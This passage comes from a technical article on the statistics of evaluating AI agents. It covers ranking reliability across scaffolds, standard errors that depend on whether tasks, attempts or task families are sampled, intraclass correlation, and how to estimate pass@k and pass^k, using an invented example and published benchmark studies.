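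It is also unclear whether the effect is as large for other models and benchmarks. Other Claude models showed the same pattern to varying degrees, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested models from other companies. On 227 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 percentage points. Anthropic still advises scepticism about any leaderboard gap below three percentage points unless the configurations are documented and match. Its staff have noticed success rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but have not measured this formally. They suggest running attempts at different times of day and on several days.

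### Is the claim about the model or the whole agent?

All of this assumes that people want to evaluate the configuration. Often they want to know which language model is best regardless of the scaffold, and one configuration's score is not enough to show that, as Huang argued.

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a method for questions like this. Researchers first choose what they want to rank, such as models. They then list the conditions over which the ranking should hold, such as tasks and scaffolds, and estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores.

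A scaffold that adds ten points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged. A scaffold that helps some models and hurts others can reverse it. Statisticians call the latter an interaction, and interactions are what make a ranking depend on the conditions of the test. If every model attempts the same *t* tasks in the same *s* scaffolds, then

ranking reliability for models = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₘₜ/*t* + *V*ₘₛ/*s* + *V*ₑ/(*ts*))

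Here *V*ₘ is the variance between models' long-run averages over all tasks and scaffolds. *V*ₘₜ is the variance from different models doing relatively better on different tasks, and *V*ₘₛ is the same for scaffolds. *V*ₑ is the remaining variance, including chance differences between attempts. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' scores in this test and their long-run averages. "Reliability" here is a form of precision, since it describes the ranking and not any agent's behaviour.

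Suppose the four variances are 1, 2, 1 and 3, in that order. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the ranking reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.04 + 0.5 + 0.03), or 0.64. Adding tasks would shrink the 0.04 and the 0.03 toward zero but leave the 0.5, so the reliability could not exceed 0.67. Using four scaffolds with the same 50 tasks would raise the reliability from 0.64 to 0.77. More attempts at each task would help even less than more tasks, because extra attempts reduce only the part of *V*ₑ that comes from chance.

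The calculation changes if the aim is to rank complete agents, meaning particular pairings of model and scaffold. Differences between scaffolds are now part of what the researchers want to measure:

ranking reliability for agents = (*V*ₘ + *V*ₛ + *V*ₘₛ) / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₛ + *V*ₘₛ + (*V*ₘₜ + *V*ₛₜ + *V*ₑ)/*t*)

where *V*ₛ is the variance between scaffolds' averages and *V*ₛₜ arises because scaffolds do relatively better on some tasks. If these are 1 and 2, the same 50 tasks give a reliability of 3 / 3.14, or 0.96. The test is therefore excellent for ranking agents and mediocre for ranking the models inside them.

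Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Their data came mainly from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which provided 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. Each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, typically a general-purpose one and one designed for that benchmark, and many combinations of model and scaffold are missing. But nine models appear on all nine benchmarks, and one scaffold appears on eight, which gave the researchers enough overlap to separate the sources of variation. They used a statistical model in which each source of variation raises or lowers the odds of success.

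For complete agents, ranking reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 across the nine benchmarks. For models, it ranged from 0.148 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.841 on CORE-Bench Hard, whose tasks involve reproducing the results of scientific papers. The researchers then calculated what the reliability would be with infinitely many tasks of the same kind. It would rise most for models on the airline tasks of τ-bench, from 0.572 to 0.669. On Online-Mind2Web, it would rise only to 0.153.

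A wider range of tests would help more. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks across all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise the reliability of an overall model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of evaluations.

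The contrast between agents and models is convincing, but the exact figures for models are much less certain. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models. For Online-Mind2Web, their estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. An interval this wide is not surprising for a benchmark with only two scaffolds. Most combinations of task, model and scaffold had only one attempt, so the researchers could not separate chance variation between attempts from other leftover variation.

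Ranking reliability also depends on which agents are compared. Models of nearly equal ability are hard to rank on any benchmark, and a set that includes some very weak models is easier. A ranking reliability of 0.99 for agents therefore doesn't mean that the order of the top two is settled or that their percentage scores are accurate. When Hardy and colleagues calculated the reliability of scores instead of rankings, it was substantially lower on every benchmark.

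A company choosing between finished products can compare agents in their usual scaffolds. But a company that plans to build its own scaffold needs to see how each model performs in several scaffolds, preferably including one like its own.

### Changing conditions on purpose

Evaluators may want to vary the wording of instructions as well as the scaffold. Customers phrase refund requests differently, for example. If an agent will face many phrasings, a success rate for one exact wording may be too narrow.

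Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on a refund task as originally worded, but chances of 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 30% on five paraphrases. Ten attempts with the original wording estimate the 80%. Two attempts with each paraphrase estimate the average over the paraphrases, which is 64%. Both are valid estimands, but the second is an average over conditions as well as over attempts:

success rate over conditions = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σ_c *v*(*c*) *p*(*x*ᵢ, *c*)

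where *p*(*x*ᵢ, *c*) is the chance of success on task *x*ᵢ under condition *c*, and *v*(*c*) is the weight of that condition. Evaluators who report this figure have to say how they produced the paraphrases and how much weight each one has. They also need several attempts with each paraphrase if they want to tell the effect of wording from chance.

Rabanser and colleagues repeated their tasks under three separate conditions: with five paraphrases of each instruction, with a 20% chance of injected faults such as failed tool calls, and with changes to names and data formats in the tools. For each condition, they divided the new success rate by the original one and capped the result at 1. Most models did nearly as well despite the faults and format changes, but paraphrasing hurt some models much more than others, a difference that a single average over all the conditions would have hidden.

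Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested cosmetic changes to the desktop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all three attempts on 61.2% of tasks when the desktop stayed the same, and on 55.7% when two of the three attempts used altered desktops. For Kimi 2.5, the figures were 35.7% and 35.5%. Keeping the desktop fixed would make Claude look more consistent than its users might find it, but would make little difference for Kimi.

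A fixed configuration is still better for finding the cause of a change. A developer who wants to know whether a software update has broken an agent should test it with the same wording and environment before and after, because extra variation would make a small decline harder to detect. The developer can then use paraphrases in a separate test.

A paraphrase also has to keep the meaning of the task. In another test, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the scoring scripts to rewrite vague instructions so that they stated what the agent had to achieve. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. This is a good way to measure how much ambiguity contributes to failure, but the clearer instructions define new tasks, so evaluators who treated both versions as paraphrases would be averaging over two different benchmarks.

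## How tasks and attempts contribute to uncertainty

Even with the configuration fixed, the invented agent's score of 77.5% could have been different if the agent had had better or worse luck on the same 40 tasks, or if the benchmark had contained other tasks.

### The sampling model

To separate the uncertainty due to tasks from the uncertainty due to attempts, statisticians treat an evaluation's data as if they were collected in two stages. Miller applies this model to questions put to language models, and Milletarì and Kundu apply it to agents.

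Evaluators draw *M* tasks independently from a population. The agent's success probability *p* can differ from task to task, and its variance across the population is τ². This between-task variance would be zero if the agent had the same chance of success on every task. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and is convenient because the variances of independent quantities add up. The agent then makes *N* attempts at each task, which are independent given that task's *p*.

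A single attempt at a task has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the success rate over *N* attempts has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Let *q* be the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the population, which measures within-task variation. The observed success rate on a randomly chosen task then has a variance of τ² + *q*/*N*, because the task could have been harder or easier and the attempts could have gone better or worse. The score is an average over *M* such tasks, and averaging *M* independent quantities divides the variance by *M*:

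variance of the score = τ²/*M* + *q*/(*MN*)

The standard error is the square root of this variance, with estimates in place of τ² and *q*. More tasks shrink both terms, but more attempts at each task shrink only *q*/(*MN*) and leave τ²/*M* unchanged.

If the claim is about a fixed set of *M* tasks, there is no task sampling, so the τ²/*M* term disappears. The variance is then *q*/(*MN*), with *q* averaged over those tasks.

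Independent attempts are less informative about tasks in general when they share a task. For someone who doesn't know the task's success probability, a success on the first attempt is evidence that the task is one of the easier ones, which makes a second success more likely. In Milletarì and Kundu's derivation, any two attempts at the same task have a covariance of τ², while attempts at different tasks have a covariance of zero. Ten attempts at one refund dispute therefore provide less information about refund disputes in general than one attempt at each of ten disputes.

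### Three standard errors for one score

The invented data give a different standard error for each of the claims that someone might make with the 77.5%.

We need *q* for the fixed-set calculation. Six tasks had five successes in ten attempts, and each contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Ten tasks had eight successes and contribute 0.16 each. The other 24 tasks, where the agent always succeeded or always failed, contribute nothing. The average over all 40 tasks is 0.0775. This estimate is slightly too low on average because each observed rate fits its own ten attempts better than the true probability would. Multiplying by *N*/(*N* − 1), or 10/9, corrects for this and gives 0.086.

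For a population of tasks, the easiest method is to treat each task's observed success rate as a single observation. The variance of the 40 rates, 0.0994, already includes the chance variation from the attempts, so no separate term is needed for it. Subtracting that variation, *q*/*N* = 0.0086, gives an estimate of 0.091 for τ².

For a population of task families, the same method applies to the eight family rates, which have a variance of 0.105.

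| What the claim covers | Unit of analysis | Standard error of the 77.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly these 40 tasks | Attempt, within its task | √(0.086 / 400) = 1.5 points |
| A population of tasks like these | Task | √(0.0994 / 40) = 5.0 points |
| A population of families like these | Family | √(0.105 / 8) = 11.5 points |

The unit of analysis is whatever the calculation treats as independently sampled. Evaluators can choose it by asking whether repeating the evaluation would involve new attempts at the same tasks, new tasks, or new families of tasks.

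Applying the bent-coin formula to all 400 attempts gives the wrong standard error for all three claims. The result, √(0.775 × 0.225 / 400) or 2.1 points, is much too small for a claim about a population of tasks or families, and too large for a claim about the fixed set because it counts differences between the tasks as luck. It would be right if the agent had attempted 400 separately drawn tasks once each. The actual 400 attempts give only about as much precision as 70 such attempts for a claim about the task population, and about 13 for a claim about families.

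Milletarì and Kundu demonstrate the mistake by simulating 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with success probabilities drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1. The score was 48.3%. Its standard error was 7.3 points when they used the task as the unit and 2.5 points when they incorrectly treated all 400 attempts as independent. The incorrect standard error kept falling as they increased the number of attempts to 100 per task, although there were still only 20 tasks. According to the variance formula, 20 tasks of this kind would typically leave a standard error of about 6.5 points even with unlimited attempts.

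### What published error bars cover

Recent benchmarks differ in what they count as uncertainty, and the same "±" can mean quite different things.

*RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that improve themselves at scientific research, calculates standard errors only from the variation between attempts at the same task, so they apply only to the benchmark's own tasks. The agent EvoScientist scored 0.5053 ± 0.0058 at first and 0.5090 ± 0.0035 after evolving. Even on those tasks, the improvement of 0.0037 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.007 if the two sets of attempts are independent.

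*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents learn unfamiliar games, makes the same choice and states it clearly. Its calculation holds the games fixed, so it leaves out differences between games. The figure after the "±" is a standard deviation for a score based on one attempt per game, so the standard error of an average over its three attempts would be smaller by a factor of √3.

Other researchers include the choice of tasks in the uncertainty. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark of what added skills contribute to agents, uses a bootstrap over tasks. This method repeatedly draws a set of tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average each time. The spread of those averages estimates the standard error without any new attempts. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, because the ordinary formula, based on the spread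 of task scores, also estimates the standard error.

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used that formula. It had agents attempt each of 146 biological data analysis problems three times and treated each problem's average as one observation. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4%, with a 95% interval from 31.3% to 45.4%. Treating the 438 attempts as independent would have narrowed the interval to roughly 34% to 43%. The same model scored 61.7% in another scaffold, so tasks and attempts are far from the only sources of variation.

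Both approaches are legitimate, but their error bars aren't comparable. A benchmark result with a standard error of half a point for a fixed set of tasks isn't necessarily more precise than one with a standard error of 3.6 points for a population of tasks.

### When tasks come in families

The model so far assumes that evaluators draw each task separately. If they draw *F* families and then *T* tasks from each, between-task variation splits into two parts:

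variance of the score = *V*_F/*F* + *V*_T/(*FT*) + *q*/(*FTN*)

*V*_F is the variance between the families' long-run success rates, and *V*_T is the variance between tasks in the same family. Writing more tasks for the existing families does not reduce *V*_F/*F*, just as making more attempts does not reduce τ²/*M*. Milletarì and Kundu extend their model in the same way, to scenarios that each have their own tools and starting state.

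The term *V*_F/*F* belongs in the calculation only when the claim extends to kinds of request that the benchmark lacks. If a company handles only these eight kinds, the families are fixed and only the tasks within them are a sample, so the term drops out.

The invented data is built to be extremely clustered. In seven of the eight families, all five tasks have the same number of successes. Real results would vary more within a family, even if its tasks were equally hard. Five tasks with an 80% chance of success would all succeed in exactly eight of ten attempts only about once in 400 times. If the 40 task results were shuffled randomly among the families, the family-based standard error would typically be about 5.0 points, so the increase to 11.5 comes entirely from the similarity within families. Eight families are also too few to estimate this standard error well, so a 95% interval based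 on them should extend more than 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

When families differ in size, evaluators can use a clustered standard error, which Miller borrows from the social sciences:

clustered variance = (1/*M*²) Σ_families (Σ_tasks (*p̂* − score))²

For each family, the formula adds up the differences between the task results and the overall score, then squares the sum. If a family has some high results and some low ones, the differences mostly cancel. If the results are all low, as in family A, the differences accumulate and the squared sum is large. On the invented data, the formula gives 10.7 points. Multiplying the variance by *F*/(*F* − 1), a correction for having few families, raises this to 11.5.

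Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models' scores on three question-answering benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage. If every question about a passage had the same result, the ratio would be roughly the square root of the number of questions per passage. For DROP, that would be about four, so results on questions about the same passage must have been strongly correlated.

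Agent benchmarks can have the same problem, to varying degrees. In *SpatialBench*, 43 problems use ovary data from a single laboratory technology, and Opus 4.5 scored 27.9% on them. It scored between 39.6% and 45.6% on data from the other four technologies. Based on the published averages, treating the five technologies as families would raise the standard error only from 3.6 points to about 4.0. An estimate from five families is very rough, but these results don't suggest clustering as severe as in the invented example.

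In software repair, the natural family of tasks is the code repository. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the benchmark's 500 tasks as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar open-source repositories. Two tasks from the same repository share conventions and code, and the model may have seen that code in training. Someone who wants to know how an agent would do on an unfamiliar company's code should therefore count repositories rather than tasks, and there are far fewer than 500 repositories.

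### More tasks or more attempts?

Suppose the evaluators of the invented agent can run 400 attempts in total. If they run 10 attempts on each of 40 tasks, the standard error for the task population is 5.0 points. If they run one attempt on each of 400 tasks, the standard error is √((0.091 + 0.086) / 400), or 2.1 points. Running 100 attempts on each of the original 40 tasks would take 4,000 attempts and reduce the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.8 points.

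Miller calculates how much extra attempts help when the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that τ² is 1/12 and *q* is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the variance of the score by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths. Unlimited attempts would cut it by only two-thirds.

Lowering the temperature to get the same benefit can backfire. Miller considers a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes either 0 or 1. The results look more stable because the variation between attempts vanishes, but τ² rises from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeating attempts cannot reduce τ², so the lowest variance the evaluators can reach triples.

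The advice to use more tasks has a practical limit, because someone has to write and check them. Let a new task cost *C* and an attempt cost *c*. A budget *B* then pays for *M* = *B*/(*C* + *cN*) tasks, and the variance of the score is

(τ² + *q*/*N*)(*C* + *cN*)/*B*

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on *N*. One is τ²*cN*, which grows with the number of attempts, and the other is *qC*/*N*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

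best *N* = √((*q*/τ²) × (*C*/*c*))

If a new task costs as much as 25 attempts, the invented data give √(0.95 × 25), or about five attempts per task. Suppose an attempt costs $2 and a task costs $50, so that the original 40 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $2,800. The same money could buy any of these designs:

| Attempts per task | Tasks | Standard error for the task population |
|---|---|---|
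| 1 | 53 | 5.8 points |
| 2 | 51 | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 46 | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 40 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 31 | 5.5 points |

Any number of attempts per task from two to ten is nearly as good as the best design, so evaluators can choose sensibly without precise estimates of τ² and *q*. If the tasks already exist, *C* is only the cost of setting one up, and the best plan is usually to run all of them once before repeating any.

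Repeating some tasks is still useful. With one attempt per task, evaluators can calculate a standard error, but they can't separate τ² from *q* or find out which tasks the agent succeeds at only sometimes. For a fixed set of tasks, more attempts are the only way to improve precision. Going from one attempt per task to ten lowers the invented score's fixed-set standard error from 4.6 points to 1.5.

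New tasks also have to include new families to substantially reduce the standard error for a population of families. If all 400 tasks came from the original eight families, that standard error would still be about 11.5 points.

### The intraclass correlation

A single number can summarize the balance between the two kinds of variation. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which researchers in psychology and medicine have long used to assess measurements, is

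ICC = τ² / (τ² + *q*)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in the outcomes of single attempts that comes from differences between tasks. An ICC of 0 means every task has the same success probability, and an ICC of 1 means the outcome of an attempt depends only on the task.

The invented data have an ICC of 0.51. The results that Aggarwal and colleagues recorded for GPT-6 Astra imply an ICC of about 0.93, since only two of the 50 tasks had both successes and failures. Repeating those tasks barely reduces the uncertainty of an estimate for a wider population of tasks. The standard error is 4.6 points with five attempts per task and would have been about 4.8 with one.

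*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the ICC with every agent's accuracy. The study used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark with three levels of difficulty that tests reasoning and tool use, and 50 from FRAMES, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Most agents attempted each question 64 times. On the full GAIA set, the ICC ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o with web search on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 with web search on the easiest. On FRAMES it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735.

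They also calculated the ICC from fewer attempts and found that it fell as attempts were added, then levelled off. They therefore recommend 8 to 16 attempts per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning.

Much of that fall comes from how they estimate the ICC. They use the variance of the observed success rates as their estimate of τ², without subtracting *q*/*N*. With few attempts, the observed rates are spread out by luck as well as by difficulty, so the estimate starts too high and comes down as *N* grows. It is possible to predict the decline from this bias alone, starting from the value at 64 attempts:

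| Attempts per question | GPT-4o, easiest level: reported | Predicted | GPT-5, hardest level: reported | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.638 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.658 | 0.659 |
| 8 | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| 16 | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.631 | 0.635 |
| 32 | 0.567 | 0.564 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 64 | 0.561 | | 0.629 | |

Subtracting *q*/*N* removes nearly all of the decline. In five of the six combinations of model and level, the corrected ICC from two attempts is within about 0.015 of the value from 64. The exception is GPT-4o on the hardest level, where the corrected ICC is 0.20 from two attempts and 0.30 from 64. That level has only 26 questions, and GPT-4o answered 6.6% of them correctly, so there were few successes from which to estimate the ICC.

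The recommended numbers of attempts therefore show when one biased estimate of the ICC stabilizes, not how many attempts an evaluator needs to estimate a success rate. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, going from 8 attempts to 32 would lower the task-population standard error only from 3.0 points to 2.8, because the number of questions would still be 26. The same increase would halve the standard error for a fixed-set claim about those questions.

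Mustahsan and colleagues rightly recommend that, for a fixed total number of attempts, evaluators use as many questions as possible before adding attempts per question. They calculate that 100 questions with 4 attempts each would have a 68% lower standard error than 10 questions with 40 each. They assume that τ² is about five times *q*, which corresponds to an ICC of 0.83 and is higher than any they measured. But if τ² were equal to *q*, the reduction would still be 65%.

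However, their general formula for the standard error treats all attempts as independent. For GPT-4o on the easiest level of GAIA, it would give 22.7% plus or minus 1.4 points. The interval in their results is plus or minus 8.7 points, which matches a calculation with the question as the unit. The method behind the results is the one to copy, rather than the formula.

Using the ICC to measure an agent's consistency is a more serious problem. On the hardest GAIA level, Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5, with an ICC of 0.629, was much more consistent than GPT-4o, with an ICC of 0.304. But their figures imply a within-question variance of about 0.094 for GPT-5 and 0.044 for GPT-4o. GPT-5's results on the same question varied more, and its ICC was higher only because its success rates differed so much between questions. GPT-4o was more consistent because it nearly always failed. On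 the outcome consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues, which equals 1 − 4*q*, GPT-4o would score about 0.83 and GPT-5 about 0.62.

For the same reason, an improvement in accuracy can be real even if the ICC falls. If developers improved the invented agent until it had a 95% chance of success on every task, its ICC would fall from 0.51 to zero. Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also rises, which would wrongly reject this one. Whether a gain is real should be judged by comparing its size with its standard error. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting within-question variance, which is a better measure of consistency than the ICC.

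Readers also need to know what the groups are to interpret an ICC. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates one in which the groups are different configurations attempting the same task, and corrects the between-group variance for noise. A high value means that the configurations really differ, which is what someone ranking them wants to know. The paper also warns against pooling raw scores from several tasks in this calculation, because differences between tasks would then be mistaken for differences between configurations.

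### Ten rounds of SWE-bench Verified

The largest of these studies of repeated attempts, by Bjarnason and colleagues, has 60,000 attempts. Each configuration was run ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with one score per run. The standard deviation of a configuration's ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points across configurations, with a median of about 1.5.

The tasks were the same in every round, so the variance between rounds estimates *q*/*M*, with *M* = 500. For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the R2E-Gym scaffold with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which gives a *q* of about 0.11. The total variance of a single attempt is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226, so about half is within tasks and half between them. This split is approximate because a standard deviation estimated from ten scores can easily be off by a quarter. With these figures, the average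 of all ten rounds has a standard error of about 0.5 points as an estimate for these 500 tasks and 1.6 points as an estimate for a population of similar tasks.

Scores for whole benchmarks vary less than results on single tasks, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, reports both kinds of variation for eight agents with three attempts per task. An agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, while its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds. The order of the top two agents never changed, so a leaderboard can be stable even when agents' results on individual tasks vary considerably.

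Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many rounds each of two agents needs before evaluators can detect a given difference. If σ is the standard deviation between rounds and Δ is the true difference between the agents, then

rounds per agent = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine rounds per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. To detect a two-point improvement, the most variable configuration would need 13 rounds and the least variable would need two.

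Since σ comes entirely from repeating the same tasks, these numbers apply to differences on the fixed set. For a task population, Miller derives a formula that adds the variation in the two agents' difference from one task to another:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √((ω² + *q*ₐ/*N* + *q*_b/*N*)/*M*)

Here ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two agents' success probabilities. If the second agent were better by the same amount on every task, ω² would be zero and Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation would work for both purposes. Miller uses 1/9 as an illustrative value, for two models whose success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. With that value and 500 tasks, evaluators could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 4.2 percentage points, even with unlimited rounds. Two versions of the same agent would probably have a much smaller ω²,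 so evaluators should estimate it from their own data.

A developer who wants to know whether an update improved an agent's results on these 500 bugs can reasonably pay for nine rounds. To learn whether the update helps with software repair in general, the developer would do better to spend most of that money on bugs from other repositories.

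## Success once, at least once, or every time

A success rate describes an agent that gets one attempt at each task. But a programmer may let an agent try five times and keep the version that works, and an airline needs the right answer every time the same refund dispute comes up. Two more measures cover these cases. For a task with success probability *p* and independent attempts,

pass@1 = *p*

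pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt therefore has a pass@5 of 99.97% and a pass^5 of 32.8%. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks, so pass@1 is the average success rate. Chen and colleagues introduced the usual estimator of pass@k in 2021 to evaluate language models that write programs, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024.

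### When each measure applies

Pass@1 suits someone who asks once and takes what the agent returns. Pass@k describes how well a product works only if a person or a program can recognise the successful attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can run five versions of a program and keep one that passes. Without the tests, the programmer has no reason to prefer any version, and picking one at random gives the same chance of success as a single attempt.

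Success in office work is often hard to recognise. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. An agent passes only if hidden checks find the right changes in the company's records and no others. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes, so an operator could not have told which attempt to keep from the agent's closing message or list of actions. A failed attempt can also do damage that a later correct attempt doesn't undo, such as crediting the wrong customer.

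Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured what a perfect checker would be worth on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop-computer tasks. Whenever the benchmark's own scorer reported a failure, they told the agent so and allowed it to try again, up to five times. The success rate of GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 64.5%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.2%. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, the rates reached 73.0% and 77.4%. (An agent that has heard about its last failure is not making an independent attempt, so pass@k does not describe these retries exactly.)

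Developers also use pass@k to judge whether further training might help. If pass@k is much higher than pass@1, the agent can sometimes complete tasks that it usually fails, and training might make those successes more common. Milletarì and Kundu caution that pass@k does not predict or limit what training can achieve. They tested Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model's success rate on banking support tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Across the whole benchmark, the changes in pass@5 and pass@20 were small enough to be due to chance, but the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose more noticeably. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do.

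Pass^k suits an agent that handles the same kind of request repeatedly with nobody checking its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

### Estimating the measures by counting

Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts at a task. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them include only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22.2%. The estimate of pass@5 is 100%, because with only two failures, every set of five includes at least one success.

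Let C(*a*, *b*) be the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, which is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. With *c* successes in *n* attempts, and *k* no larger than *n*,

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

estimate of pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Both estimators are unbiased, which means that if evaluators repeated the *n* attempts many times, the average of their estimates would approach the true value. On the invented data they give:

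| Successes in 10 attempts | Number of tasks | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 10 | 100% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| **All** | **40** | **89.9%** | **55.6%** |

So the agent that succeeds in 77.5% of single attempts would, on average, succeed at least once in five attempts on 89.9% of tasks and all five times on 55.6%.

The plug-in estimate of pass^5, which raises each task's observed success rate to the fifth power and averages the results, is too high on average. Here it gives 58.7%. The bias arises because overestimating *p* raises *p*⁵ by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If a task's true success probability is 50%, its true pass^5 is 3.1%. Observed rates of 60% and 40% would give estimates of 7.8% and 1.0%, which average 4.4%. Over all possible outcomes of ten attempts, the plug-in estimate averages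 6.7%, more than twice the true value. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the method is equivalent to picking five of the recorded attempts with repeats allowed, so it can count one success several times.

For a single task, the bias matters little compared with the noise. When the true probability is 80%, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 28 percentage points for the plug-in estimate and 29 for the unbiased one. But averaging over tasks reduces only the noise. Over 40 such tasks, the noise in either estimate falls to less than five points, while the plug-in estimate remains about eight points too high.

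### Why the order of averaging matters

A larger mistake is to start from the overall success rate. Raising 77.5% to the fifth power gives 28.0%, half the correct estimate of pass^5. That calculation treats every task as if it had a 77.5% chance of success, when the agent succeeded on every attempt at half of them. The same shortcut would put pass@5 at 99.9%, although the agent never succeeded on four of the 40 tasks. Whenever success rates vary between tasks, using the overall rate makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high for *k* above 1. Evaluators should calculate each measure for each task and then average across tasks.

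The 28.0% estimates the chance that the agent gets five requests all right when each is a random draw from tasks like these. Pass^5, which is 55.6% here, concerns five attempts at the same task, whose outcomes are correlated. An operator needs the 28.0% to estimate how often the agent will handle five varied requests without a mistake, and the 55.6% to estimate how often five customers with the same problem will all get the right answer.

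### The variance of pass^k

The pass^k estimate for a task is an average over all the ways of picking *k* attempts from *n*. These sets overlap, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Two sets with *r* attempts in common contain 2*k* − *r* different attempts, and the chance that all of those succeed is *p*²ᵏ⁻ʳ. If the sets had nothing in common, the chance would be *p*²ᵏ. The variance averages the difference over all pairs of sets:

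variance = Σᵣ [C(*k*, *r*) × C(*n* − *k*, *k* − *r*) / C(*n*, *k*)] × (*p*²ᵏ⁻ʳ − *p*²ᵏ), for *r* from 1 to *k*

The part in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen sets share exactly *r* attempts. Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* gives the variance of the pass@k estimate.

If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task, its success rate estimated from ten attempts has a standard error of 13 percentage points. For pass^5, the probability that five attempts all succeed, the standard error is 29 points. With only five attempts, the estimate of pass^5 could only be 0% or 100%, and its standard error would be 47 points.

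Evaluators don't know *p*, so they substitute the observed success rate. For a claim about a population of tasks or families, they can instead use the spread of the task or family estimates, as they do for the success rate.

| Measure | Estimate | Standard error: exactly these tasks | Population of tasks | Population of families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 77.5% | 1.5 points | 5.0 points | 11.5 points |
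| pass@5 | 89.9% | 0.5 points | 4.8 points | 10.0 points |
| pass^5 | 55.6% | 2.3 points | 7.2 points | 17.0 points |

Pass^5 is the least certain of the three here, because raising probabilities to the fifth power spreads the tasks further apart.

### Ten successes in ten attempts

The fixed-set standard errors for pass@5 and pass^5 are somewhat too small. When an agent succeeds on every attempt at a task, its observed success rate is 100%, and the variance formula returns zero. The 20 tasks with perfect records therefore add nothing to the standard errors, even though they supply 50 of the 55.6 points of pass^5.

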